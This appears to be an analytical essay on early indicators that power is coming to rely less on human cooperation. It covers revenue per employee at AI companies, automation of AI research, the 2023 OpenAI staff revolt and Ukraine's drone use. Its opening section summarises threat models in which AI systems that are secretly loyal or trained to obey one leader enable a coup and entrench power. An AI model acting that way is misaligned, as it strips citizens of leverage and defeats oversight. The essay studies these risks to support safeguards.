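# Early signs that power is coming to depend less on human cooperation

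## Why power depends on cooperation, and what an early sign would have to show

Rulers, generals and company directors do very little of their organisations' work themselves. A president signs an order, officials decide what it means in practice, police officers enforce it, and clerks process the payroll. Any of these people can refuse, go slow, or do the job badly on purpose. A leader who expects many people to refuse usually has to bargain or drop the plan, and this has limited dictators as well as elected governments.

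Artificial intelligence (AI) and robots could affect that limit because they offer another way to get the work done. Dependence on human cooperation is how much an organisation or ruler would lose if the people who do its work refused. It could shrink for years before it disappears, if it ever does, and people who want to respond would need to notice while it is shrinking. No validated index of this dependence seems to exist. Figures on staff numbers, drones and strikes are easy to find, but they mean little without an account of why dependence might fall and what it consists of.

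### How AI could remove the need for people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the claim that power depends on cooperation most plainly. It examines the risk that a small group, or even one person, uses AI to seize a state. Even a dictator needs people to use force, officials to govern and workers to produce goods and services, so power is spread among a great many people under any constitution.

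Forethought argues that AI could end this arrangement by supplying workers who obey a single leader. Generals have to earn and keep their soldiers' loyalty, which they would not need to do with robots trained to follow orders. In one scenario, this happens without anyone planning a coup at the outset. As tensions rise, a military hurriedly buys AI-controlled robots, and the head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders without settling which takes priority, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order. Power could also be seized using AI systems secretly loyal to somebody outside the chain of command, or by a few people with sole access to the best AI for weapons design, strategy and hacking. Automation need not be complete, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Once the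 new ruler is in place, strikes and civil disobedience may lose their effect because AI can do the work instead, and he can eventually dispense with the allies who helped him. All of this assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields and can run robots capable of soldiering and manual labour, which Forethought's report placed well beyond the systems of April 2025.

Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a sense of the human numbers that large undertakings have needed: 130,000 people on the Manhattan Project at its peak, and 1.5 million to run Amazon. Leaders had to convince those people that the work was good, or at least acceptable. (The Manhattan Project is an awkward example, since most of its workers did not know that they were building a bomb. People can cooperate without knowing what they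 are cooperating with.)

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is plotting to take power. They give two reasons why economies and states serve people tolerably well. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought to run, so they have to keep people fed, schooled and more or less willing. Kulveit and colleagues call this second influence implicit alignment, "alignment" being the degree to which a system gives people what they want, and they suspect that it may matter more than elections do. A state that needs skilled taxpayers and motivated soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Its laws pass through officials who use their discretion, and its police can question an order. AI weakens all of this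 as each firm and ministry adopts it for ordinary reasons, chiefly that its rivals are doing the same. Nobody has to want the result, which may leave no human in charge.

The closest they come to evidence is the rentier state, a country that lives on oil or similar income and so depends less on its citizens' taxes. Such states can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and their citizens take less part in politics. The comparison is a good one, but it covers only money, and an oil state still needs human soldiers and police. Norway is an obvious counterexample, although it was an established democracy before it found oil, which suggests that the order of events matters.

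*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, defines an extreme case as one where AI helps a few people to gain power, they use it to disempower a majority, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. It treats "human redundancy" as part of the entrenchment. People have kept a stake in the institutions around them through their labour, their purchasing power, their role in armies and the need for their cooperation in government, and automation could undermine each of these. The paper lists this separately from "unitary leadership", in which a ruler no longer needs the generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could otherwise remove him. The distinction is useful because a president could become independent of his inner circle while still needing several million workers, or the reverse.

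The accounts differ on what role replacing people plays. For Forethought it makes a coup possible, while for Stead and Hobbs it mainly stops anyone undoing the damage afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that needs no coup. These differences affect where to look for early signs, although none of these writers draws the comparison. If the danger is a coup, a few automated units stationed near a capital would matter more than anything in the employment statistics. Signs of slow displacement would instead appear in the tax base and in labour's share of national income. Kulveit and colleagues put that share at around 60% in the United States for over a century, so a long fall would stand out.

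All three argue from mechanisms, and none measures how far dependence on human cooperation has already fallen. There are also reasons to doubt that these mechanisms will have the predicted effects. Human participation has never guaranteed decent government. Kulveit and colleagues concede that states have revoked rights and carried out genocides while still relying on people. They reply only that such systems left people some influence and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. Hadshar lists opposing forces, including commercial competition that keeps capable AI in many hands and tools that make government more transparent.

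Dependence may also shift to other people instead of ending. Stead and Hobbs report that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A ministry that replaces its clerks with rented AI still depends on people, but they are the far fewer people who run the data centre, and their interests differ from the clerks'.

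### What it means to depend on someone

The word "depend" carries a lot of weight in these arguments, and the sociologist Richard Emerson gave it a usable definition more than sixty years ago. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling people or groups powerful and leaving it there. Someone may dominate one person and take orders from another, so power is a property of a relation, and "X has power" is an empty statement until it specifies over whom. In his definition, A's dependence on B grows with how much A wants the things that B helps to provide, and shrinks with how readily A can get them elsewhere. The cost of going elsewhere counts as well, since an alternative that would ruin A is hardly an alternative. Power is the other side of the same coin:

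power of A over B = dependence of B on A

The equation also holds with the letters reversed. A clerk depends on the ministry for a salary at the same time as the ministry depends on the clerk for finished files. Emerson called the difference between these two dependences a power advantage. The clerk's position can therefore get worse because the ministry needs clerks less or because the clerk needs the job more, and only the first has anything to do with automation.

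Emerson illustrated the theory with children. A and B have only each other to play with, and they take turns. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B. B is as good a playmate as before, but A now needs B less, and Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate, without any of them necessarily understanding what was happening. Most of the present worry follows the same pattern, with an employer as A, its staff as B and an AI system as the new child. The shift begins as soon as A has an alternative to B, even if A rarely uses it. An employer who could plausibly automate a job may gain bargaining power in wage talks before buying any machines. If so, a count of installed machines would show the change late.

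Weaker parties can strengthen their position by combining. If one clerk refuses, the ministry can turn to another, but if the whole office refuses, it must deal with them as a group. Emerson read Marx's call to the workers of the world, and the growth of organised labour, in this way. A question about refusal should therefore be about a group that could act together, since almost any individual is replaceable.

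### The refusal test

Emerson declined to say how anyone should measure dependence. He thought that a concept this general has no single proper measure, and that several reasonable measures of it need not even agree with one another. A rough one does follow from his two variables, though. How much A wants what B provides shows up as the loss that A suffers for each day without it. How readily A can get it elsewhere shows up as replacement time, the time an organisation needs to restore a function after the people who performed it refuse. Multiplying them gives:

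loss from refusal = loss per day × replacement time

The refusal test for any supposed sign of change is to ask what the organisation would lose, and for how long, if the people involved stopped cooperating.

Suppose a parcel company employs 400 people to sort parcels by hand. If they all walk out, the company loses $1 million a day, and an agency can supply replacements in five days. The company then installs sorting machines and keeps 200 people, most of them technicians who know that particular system. A walkout still stops every parcel, but finding and training new technicians takes thirty days. Two years later, the machines' manufacturer offers a contract under which its own technicians will arrive within two days of a call.

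| Stage (invented figures) | Staff | Loss per day | Replacement time | Loss from refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by hand | 400 | $1 million | 5 days | $5 million |
| Sorting by machine | 200 | $1 million | 30 days | $30 million |
| Machine, with the manufacturer's contract | 200 | $1 million | 2 days | $2 million |

When the machines came in, headcount halved and the loss from refusal rose sixfold, or twelvefold per worker. The staff gained leverage, meaning the ability of a group to change a decision by withholding its cooperation. When the company signed the contract, nobody lost a job and nothing changed on the sorting floor, yet leverage fell by more than nine-tenths. An observer who tracked only headcount would have misread the first change and missed the second. (The manufacturer's technicians could refuse too, of course, and the company now depends on them.)

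The multiplication is cruder than the theory behind it. It treats every day of a stoppage as equally costly, although a shop with full shelves loses little in the first week and a great deal in the third. It leaves out any extra cost of the replacements once they are at work. It also assumes that the people refusing can hold out, but if their savings last ten days, a replacement time of thirty days is worth only ten to them. The test gives a rough number for the parcel company, but it is better treated as a question for a regime, where the multiplication can fail entirely. A government that would fall within three days of its police staying at home would fall whether training new police took thirty days or three hundred.

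### Why the signs have to come early

If power stopped depending on people entirely, this would be obvious without an indicator, but by then the people with most reason to object would have little left to bargain with. Workers, soldiers and officials have often won legal limits and staffing agreements because they could withhold their cooperation, and they would need the same leverage to win protection against being replaced. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the shift away from relying on people may disable the usual means of correcting course. Hadshar adds that people may not understand what is happening, particularly if AI advances very fast or somebody is deliberately obscuring it, and that those in authority could remove safeguards that became inconvenient. Forethought wants safeguards in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup, partly because some of them, such as the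 terms on which a company supplies AI to a government, are hard for one side to remove once they exist.

An early sign has to leave enough time to respond. Suppose a group's leverage is falling steadily and in eight years will be too small to force a new law through (the numbers are again invented). If getting such a law takes three years, the sign has to appear within the first five to be of use, however accurate it is.

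Leverage need not fall steadily, as the parcel company shows, and a temporary rise could easily reassure people at the wrong moment. But people other than clerks and soldiers could also respond. Hadshar points out that most powerful people today would lose out too if a rival gained this kind of control, so they have their own reasons to prevent it.

### What makes an indicator useful

Economists have long used leading indicators, which are measures that change before the outcome of interest, early enough to act on. Building permits are a standard one for forecasting recessions. Builders apply for permits before they hire crews and order materials, so permits tend to fall before a recession starts. But in the United States permits dropped steeply in 1966 and no recession followed, and they gave little warning of the 2001 recession. Forecasters still use them because they usually give enough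 warning to be useful, the errors are tolerable, and hardly anyone applies for a permit to mislead forecasters.

The same standards apply here. A false alarm occurs when the signal moves but dependence has not fallen, as when a company cuts staff in a slump and hires them back a year later. A miss occurs when dependence falls but the signal doesn't move, as with the manufacturer's contract. Triggering the alarm at smaller movements gives more lead time and fewer misses, but it also produces more false alarms, because every measure contains noise, meaning movement caused by something other than a change in dependence.

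Economists can check how often a recession signal has been wrong, because recessions recur. Nobody has a comparable record of states or large companies that stopped needing people, so the case for any signal of that change has to rest on the reasoning that connects it to what happens when people refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues call for a range of measures, including AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and the role of AI in security forces. They leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. The refusal test gives a partial answer. If the staff walk out and the work carries on without them, the system has displaced their leverage, even if they had found it helpful.

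Resistance to gaming is probably the hardest quality to find. Gaming means deliberately changing or misreporting a measure without changing the underlying facts, and it is one form of a wider problem known as Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version, quoted in *Goodhart's Law* by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, is better known: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

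*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this can happen. The simplest doesn't require bad faith. If a measure equals the real quantity plus random noise, then choosing the highest scores also selects for noise. Suppose both parts follow a bell curve and noise accounts for half the variation. If a company scores ten points above average on an index of automation, the best estimate is that it is really only five points above average. Anyone who picks the most extreme company on a list to make a point about the future is therefore selecting partly for luck.

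A measure can also fail at extreme values, because a relationship that holds in the ordinary range may change outside it. Staff numbers might track dependence among companies that all work by hand, but wrongly suggest low dependence at a company run by a few irreplaceable technicians. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call the causal form, the person relying on the measure breaks it by intervening. Their example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which does not improve their learning. A law requiring a human signature on every automated decision could similarly maintain the number of human reviewers without giving them the time or authority to refuse.

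In the remaining form, the adversarial one, someone with different aims makes the measure misleading. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly apocryphal, of British officials in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. Organizations could have reasons to understate or overstate their dependence on people. A company raising money has a reason to look as if it hardly needs staff, and a government automating its police has a reason to look as if officers still make the decisions.

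The evidence that is hardest to fake comes from actual refusals, such as a strike by parcel sorters, when people can see whether the parcels still move. Such evidence is scarce because power in Emerson's sense is a potential that can be observed only when one side demands something the other would rather not give, and people who expect to lose a strike mostly don't call one. Between refusals, observers have to rely on figures published for other purposes. AI companies supply some of the most striking figures, but their investors like to see a lot of revenue from very few people.

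## Revenue and output per employee at AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, filed to sell its shares to the public for the first time. It told investors that its revenue per employee had passed $6.6 million for the 12 months to 30 September, up from $1.4 million a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Its workforce had also grown, from roughly 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300, so the rise in revenue per employee probably doesn't mean that Anthropic could soon do without most of its staff.

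### Four companies and six ratios

A rough check supports Anthropic's figure. The company took in $4.59 billion in 2025, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports, and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, a rise of 1,206% according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Together these imply about $35.3 billion for the 12 months to September 2026, or $6.7 million for each of 5,300 people, so Anthropic seems to have divided by its staff on the last day of the period. The earlier ratio of $1.4 million implies a workforce of about 2,000 in September 2025, so the average over the year was perhaps 3,600. Dividing by that average would have given a higher figure of nearly $10 million.

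OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private and publishes much less. A Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, put its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $10 billion, citing one unnamed person. OpenAI declined to comment. Its headcount is less certain. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times and two more unnamed people, reported about 4,500 staff in March and a plan to reach about 8,000 during the year. If hiring was steady, OpenAI had around 6,900 employees at the end of September, but this is a guess.

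For comparison, *The AI Regime* (Moggi, 2026) gives round figures for Microsoft and Amazon. They come from recent financial years and have different dates from the other figures.

| Company and measure | Revenue | Employees | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 12 months to September 2026 | $35.3 billion | 5,300 | $6.7 million |
| Anthropic, third quarter × 4 | $67.8 billion | 5,300 | $12.8 million |
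| OpenAI, third quarter × 4 | $40 billion | 6,900 (estimated) | $5.8 million |
| OpenAI, run rate | $50 billion | 6,900 (estimated) | $7.2 million |
| Microsoft, recent year | about $210 billion | about 220,000 | about $1 million |
| Amazon, recent year | over $500 billion | about 1.5 million | about $0.3 million |

A run rate is recent sales scaled up to a full year. An auditor has to sign the annual accounts in a filing like Anthropic's, but half-year figures are normally unaudited, and nobody audits a run rate. OpenAI told investors in September that its run rate was about $50 billion, according to a Russian report, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) ("OpenAI earned a record $10 billion in a quarter"). Late that month, Axios cited unnamed sources for a figure 40% higher in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. The higher figure would put OpenAI's revenue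 per employee at about $10 million.

The two companies also count sales differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic books the whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI books only its own share of some sales made through cloud providers. If a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $20, the same work by the same staff counts as $100 of revenue under one method and $80 under the other. Months before the full filing appeared, Futurum Group warned in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* that the practice inflates Anthropic's headline figures relative to those of its peers.

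Accounting differences are too small to explain the gap with Microsoft. The gap with Amazon mostly reflects Amazon's business, which needs many workers to move parcels. Revenue per employee is therefore safer for following one company over time than for ranking several, though even then it can mislead. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November. If OpenAI kept hiring to plan, its revenue per employee fell by about a tenth in two months because sales had stalled. Anthropic gets about a quarter of its revenue from five customers. If all five left, its revenue per employee would drop from $6.7 million to $5 million without any change in what its staff do.

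### What goes into the ratio

A company's value added is its revenue minus what it buys from other companies. If "workers" means employees plus contractors, revenue per employee splits into three factors:

revenue per employee = value added per worker × workers per employee × revenue per dollar of value added

The second and third factors can rise without anyone's labour becoming less necessary. The second rises when a company moves staff to an outside agency, and the third rises when it resells more of what other companies make. Only the first factor arguably measures what people produce, and even that depends on prices.

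Suppose a software company with 100 staff sells a million subscriptions at $100 each. It doubles the price and keeps every customer, so revenue per employee rises from $1 million to $2 million, though the same people do the same work. By the refusal test, the company now depends more on its staff, because it would lose twice as much per day if they walked out and the service stopped.

Moggi, who is affiliated with the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, argues that revenue per employee at AI companies largely reflects pricing power and control over models and computing that customers cannot easily get elsewhere. A steelworks' output can be measured in tonnes per worker, but a language model's answers have no standard unit because their worth depends on who asked and what they do next, so output has to be measured in money. On this view, revenue per employee measures how much value a company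 captures, and much of that value may be rent, meaning income from owning something scarce. Moggi does think that AI companies save labour internally by automating code, documentation and customer service, but he also attributes high ratios to expansion through computers instead of staff and to the data that customers supply by using the product.

The paper doesn't estimate how large the rents are, and the AI companies' accounts don't fit the argument well, because owners of scarce things usually make money. In the third quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, and Anthropic lost $567 million on about $17 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). If there are rents, others are collecting a good part of them, perhaps chipmakers, cloud companies or staff. OpenAI has also cut prices sharply while its revenue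 grew, so its output, by any measure, must have grown faster than its revenue. Moggi is right that revenue per employee doesn't measure output, but it can understate output growth as well as overstate it.

Computing is these companies' largest outside purchase. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue. Mint puts its long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, while *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) cites a New York Times tally of contracts worth up to $807 billion. One of these, with Amazon, is worth $110 billion and runs until 2036. Claude would stop without the work of technicians, electricians and chip engineers at the suppliers, who are not counted among Anthropic's 5,300 employees.

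Employee counts also leave out contractors. People who label data, grade a model's answers or write examples for it to learn from often work for outside suppliers, and the AI company records their pay as a purchase. A company could rely on thousands of them and report no more employees than one that used none.

### Anthropic's value added per worker

Anthropic's filing has enough data to repeat the calculation for the first half of 2026, with some assumptions. Value added is the money left to pay staff and owners, so it equals personnel costs plus operating profit. Anthropic had personnel costs of $3.152 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so its value added was $2.459 billion.

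| Step | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | reported |
| Compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | reported |
| Other purchases | $4.88 billion | the remainder |
| Value added | $2.46 billion | personnel costs minus operating loss |
| Average employees | 3,600 | assumed, from steady growth |
| Revenue per employee, at a yearly rate | $9.0 million | calculated |
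| Value added per employee, at a yearly rate | $1.4 million | calculated |
| Contractors | 3,600, each paid $100,000 a year | assumed |
| Value added per worker, at a yearly rate | $0.7 million | calculated |

The last step counts the contractors as workers, so it moves their pay out of purchases and into value added. The ratio of one contractor per employee is invented. With one for every four employees, the result is $1.1 million. "Other purchases" probably includes some wear on Anthropic's equipment, which many economists would leave in value added, but the company spent only $482 million on equipment in the half-year, so the correction should be small.

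Subtracting outside purchases removes more than four-fifths of the headline ratio, even before counting contractors. The remainder would still be a lot for one person to produce in a year, but it fluctuates greatly. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives minus $1.6 billion, because Anthropic was then spending far more on outside purchases than it earned. The company was paying in 2025 to develop models that it would sell later, and half-yearly accounts can put that spending and the resulting revenue in different periods, so the change doesn't mean that its employees went from destroying value to creating it within a year.

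OpenAI's value added in the third quarter of 2026 was almost certainly negative, because it would be positive only if personnel had cost more than the $10.9 billion operating loss. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, gives one of the few public figures for OpenAI's personnel costs, £258 million for 110 staff. Even if all 6,900 employees worldwide cost as much on average, the total would be about $5 billion a quarter. So a company can take in nearly $6 million a year per employee while producing output worth less than the inputs it consumes.

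### More code, and what came of it

These sums don't measure how much labour AI has saved inside the companies, but Anthropic offers investors some more direct figures. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

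The share of code written by AI has moved strangely. In late January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding product put it at "pretty much 100%", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave over 80% for May, and then came the 90% in the filing. It is unlikely that Claude wrote everything, then less, then more again. The figures probably count different things, such as all code or only the code that engineers merge into the final product. (A company is also liable for what it tells investors in a share offering, which encourages more careful counting than an interview does.)

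Anthropic also valued its own use of Claude at the rates it charges customers. The total exceeded the company's monthly personnel costs in April 2026, and by September it was more than 250 times its January level. This is weak evidence that Claude was doing more work than the staff, because Anthropic sets those rates itself and left share awards out of personnel costs. Share awards rose by $1.9 billion in the first half of the year, so they must have made up at least three-fifths of the full $3.152 billion personnel bill. Staff numbers did not fall as use of Claude grew. The total measures how much AI the company uses. Heavy use could mean that Claude replaces people, or that it makes each employee worth giving a lot of computing.

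Code is an intermediate product, and customers don't pay for lines of it. When Demirer, Musolff and Yang tried to follow code through to finished software, they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). At the upper figure, programmers produced 2.8 times as much code and 1.3 times as many releases, or more than twice as much code per release. Something after the coding stage was holding the work back. Review, testing and deciding what to build are plausible candidates, and people still do much of that work. Rai reports that Anthropic's own engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing the AI's work. If so, AI has moved the stage at which people could disrupt the work by refusing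 to do it, and may have made the people at that stage harder to replace.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, measures reliance on human work more directly than revenue or output per employee does. It estimates that the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings, which could bias them in either direction, since a model might overrate its own part or give too much credit to the person who typed the request.

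Even if the 26% were rated perfectly, it would not settle the refusal test, because the effect of a walkout also depends on how the tasks fit together and whether any work continues without supervisors. Suppose a research project has ten steps that must be done in order, and Claude leads nine of them while a person does the tenth. The index would be 90%, but a walkout would stop the whole project. If there were instead ten separate projects, nine of them led by Claude, the index would still be 90%, but a walkout would stop only one.

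### When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave

There has been one large test of employees' leverage at a leading AI company. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign unless the directors reinstated him and stepped down. Microsoft had offered to hire anyone who left. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and all but one of the directors who had removed him left the board.

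OpenAI already had high revenue per employee when its staff overturned a decision of its board. The Information had reported a month earlier that revenue was running at about $1.3 billion a year, or $1.7 million per employee, well above Moggi's figure for Microsoft. The board could have kept the models and the office, but it had no way to replace 700 specialists before the customers and investors left, even though OpenAI's revenue per employee would have ranked it among the companies in the world least dependent on their staff.

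The threat was unusually strong for several reasons. Microsoft's offer let the signatories hold out indefinitely, a planned sale of employees' shares was in jeopardy, which gave them a financial reason to sign, and most of the senior managers supported them. The revolt also strengthened the chief executive against the board that was supposed to oversee him. This suggests that staff at AI companies have real leverage, but that it does not necessarily restrain powerful people.

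According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake chooses most of the board. The seven founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and employees receive a special class of shares that can vote only on certain matters. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees sided with them.

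If every researcher at Anthropic stopped work, its computers would go on answering customers for a while, so the loss in the first week might be small. But models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1*, so a company that could not make new models might lose much of its business within a year. That is an upper estimate, because many customers take the newest model on offer and would have stayed with the old one if nothing better appeared. They would leave only if a rival kept improving its models. Researchers' leverage therefore comes partly from competition, and each company would lose less business if researchers stopped work everywhere at once than if only its own did.

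High pay also suggests that AI companies still depend on their staff. OpenAI would be unlikely to spend £2.3 million a year on someone it could easily do without, although part of that sum reflects the rising value of its shares. Emerson argued that dependence is mutual, and employees with this much of their wealth in company shares could lose a lot if a walkout damaged the company.

In 2026, staff pressure has focused on the speed of AI development, and little change can be traced to it. The staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" shared a theme with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published that September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, along with coordination across the industry and between governments. According to thezvi, Anthropic's filing commits it to the evaluators but makes any further steps depend on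 the rest of the industry. This is a concession of sorts, but it is weak evidence of staff leverage because Amodei wanted it too.

The comparison with 2023 helps explain the difference in results. OpenAI's staff then asked for something the board could grant in an afternoon, and they had other jobs available within days. No single board can slow down an industry, and a letter puts no pressure on a company unless its signers are prepared to stop working. If they did stop, the company with the most principled staff would fall behind first. The small result in 2026 therefore doesn't show that AI has made the staff dispensable, and may only reflect that they haven't refused to work.

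### How companies can improve the figure

Outsourcing is the easiest way for a company to raise its revenue per employee. If Anthropic moved 1,000 of its 5,300 people to a supplier and kept paying for their work, its revenue per employee would rise from $6.7 million to $8.2 million. It would still depend on those people almost as much, and it would also depend on the supplier's managers.

Companies also have discretion in calculating run rates, because no accounting rule fixes how many days of sales to scale up or how to treat a large one-off order. Axios reports that Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, although the company booked about half that in the year. Both figures can be accurate when sales are growing that fast. But a company can make its revenue per employee look higher by quoting the run rate when sales are rising and the past year's revenue when they are falling.

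Among ordinary employers, the sign to watch is how they explain layoffs. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) notes that OpenAI was planning to hire while other companies cut staff or paused recruitment, often citing AI as the reason. Some of those companies will be right. But a company that loses 10% of its sales and dismisses 20% of its staff also raises its revenue per employee by an eighth, and it has a reason to cite AI because investors prefer to hear about AI adoption than about lost customers. It is hard to tell which explanation is true when the layoffs are announced. If the company later rehires for the same jobs or brings in contractors to do them, AI probably had not replaced the workers.

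Goodhart's law suggests that revenue per employee will become a less reliable measure as investors value it more. Anthropic already presents the ratio to investors as evidence of its productivity.

### Disclosures that would make the signal better

Some improvements to the data would cost very little. Companies could publish revenue and headcount for the same date, state revenue with and without the share that cloud partners keep, and count contractors in full-time equivalents. They could also report value added, which most large companies can work out from accounts they already keep. An outside body could rate a sample of the tasks in Anthropic's index without knowing how Claude had rated them.

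Better figures for revenue and output per employee would give a cleaner measure of productivity. To learn how much a company depends on its employees, an outsider would need to know which teams can stop the service or the development of the next model, how many people are on those teams, and how long it takes to train a replacement. It would also help to know what share of its tasks the AI completes without a person stepping in.

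An AI company could partly test how much its work depends on employees by sending a whole team home for two weeks, leaving its AI agents running, and publishing a list of what stopped. Many banks similarly require certain employees to take two consecutive weeks of leave, because a fraud that needs daily attention tends to come to light while the person is away.

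## Drones and ground robots in armed forces

An army at war cannot withdraw soldiers just to test whether it can manage without them. Ukraine has come closer to that test than most armies because it is short of soldiers and has been giving some of their work to machines. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an assault by ground robots without accompanying infantry, which Russian drones defeated. Even a success would have shown only that infantry did not have to accompany the robots, since most of Ukraine's ground robots are still individually controlled by people at a distance.

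### Who issues the figures

President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was producing 10 million drones a year and set a target of 20 million, as Struck-Feshchenko reported in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). He has good reason to quote large numbers, because foreign governments pay for many of the drones and Ukraine has begun to export them. His total is also hard to reconcile with claims by Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, who said Ukraine could make 8 to 9 million first-person-view (FPV) drones alone, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). An FPV drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers through goggles, usually into its target. Firsov added that Ukraine was making even more bombers and interceptors than FPV drones, which would bring the total to at least 16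 million.

In October, Ukraine's defence ministry issued a press release about its drone purchases, which Kyiv Independent covered in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) and UA.News in *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026). The ministry had counted contracts and deliveries, not production. Deliveries of FPV drones had reached almost 3.7 times their earlier level, a rise of about 270%, and contracts for them were 54% above the total for all of 2025. Readers could mistake these four growth rates (370%, 300%, 270% and 54%) for measures of the same quantity.

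The ministry's count of ground robot missions is more consistent. It rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to 31,398 in October, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The great majority were supply runs. Units log each successful mission in DELTA, the army's battlefield information system, and earn "e-points" to spend on equipment. The points give units a reason to log every mission, so some of the growth may come from better record-keeping. UA.News' *For the first time, the Defense Forces' ground units carried out more* reports that specialists from Brave1, the government's defence technology programme, verify the entries.

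Figures for drones' effect in combat are dated or imprecise. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. People often misquote this as a share of casualties. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed in January 2026 that drones were responsible for more than 80% of hits on enemy targets. He cited video confirmation of about 820,000 hits in 2025, but a count based on video favours drones over artillery because drones carry cameras.

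The figures on personnel are the weakest, and there seems to be no reliable public count of everyone in Ukraine's army who works with drones. In 2024 Ukraine created a separate branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Its commander, Robert Brovdi, has said that it makes up about 2% of the armed forces and is responsible for roughly a third of Russian losses. However, he was competing for recruits and money when he said this, and the 2% omits the many drone crews in ordinary brigades.

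### Machines, damage and people

A "share of drones" can refer to machines bought, damage done or people no longer needed, and one of these can change without the others. Watling and Reynolds also found that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. If 70% fail, only 3 million of every 10 million drones reach their targets, and better Russian jamming could force Ukraine to buy twice as many for the same result. Drones can also account for a larger share of the damage only because the artillery has run out of shells.

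Neither figure is enough to tell how many people the army could spare. Ten million drones a year is about 27,000 a day. If a team of four can fly 20 a day, flying them all would take nearly 1,400 teams, or about 5,500 people on duty every day, plus more to cover rest, illness and repairs. Doubling production to 20 million would double the number of people needed unless each team could fly more drones.

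Ground robots come closer to replacing people, but they still do only a small share of the Ukrainian army's work. In October they completed about 1,000 missions a day. If each mission saved two soldiers a day's work, the robots did the work of about 2,000 people. That is about 0.2% of the army's strength, which Zelensky put at 880,000 in January 2025. This estimate doesn't subtract the people who operated the robots.

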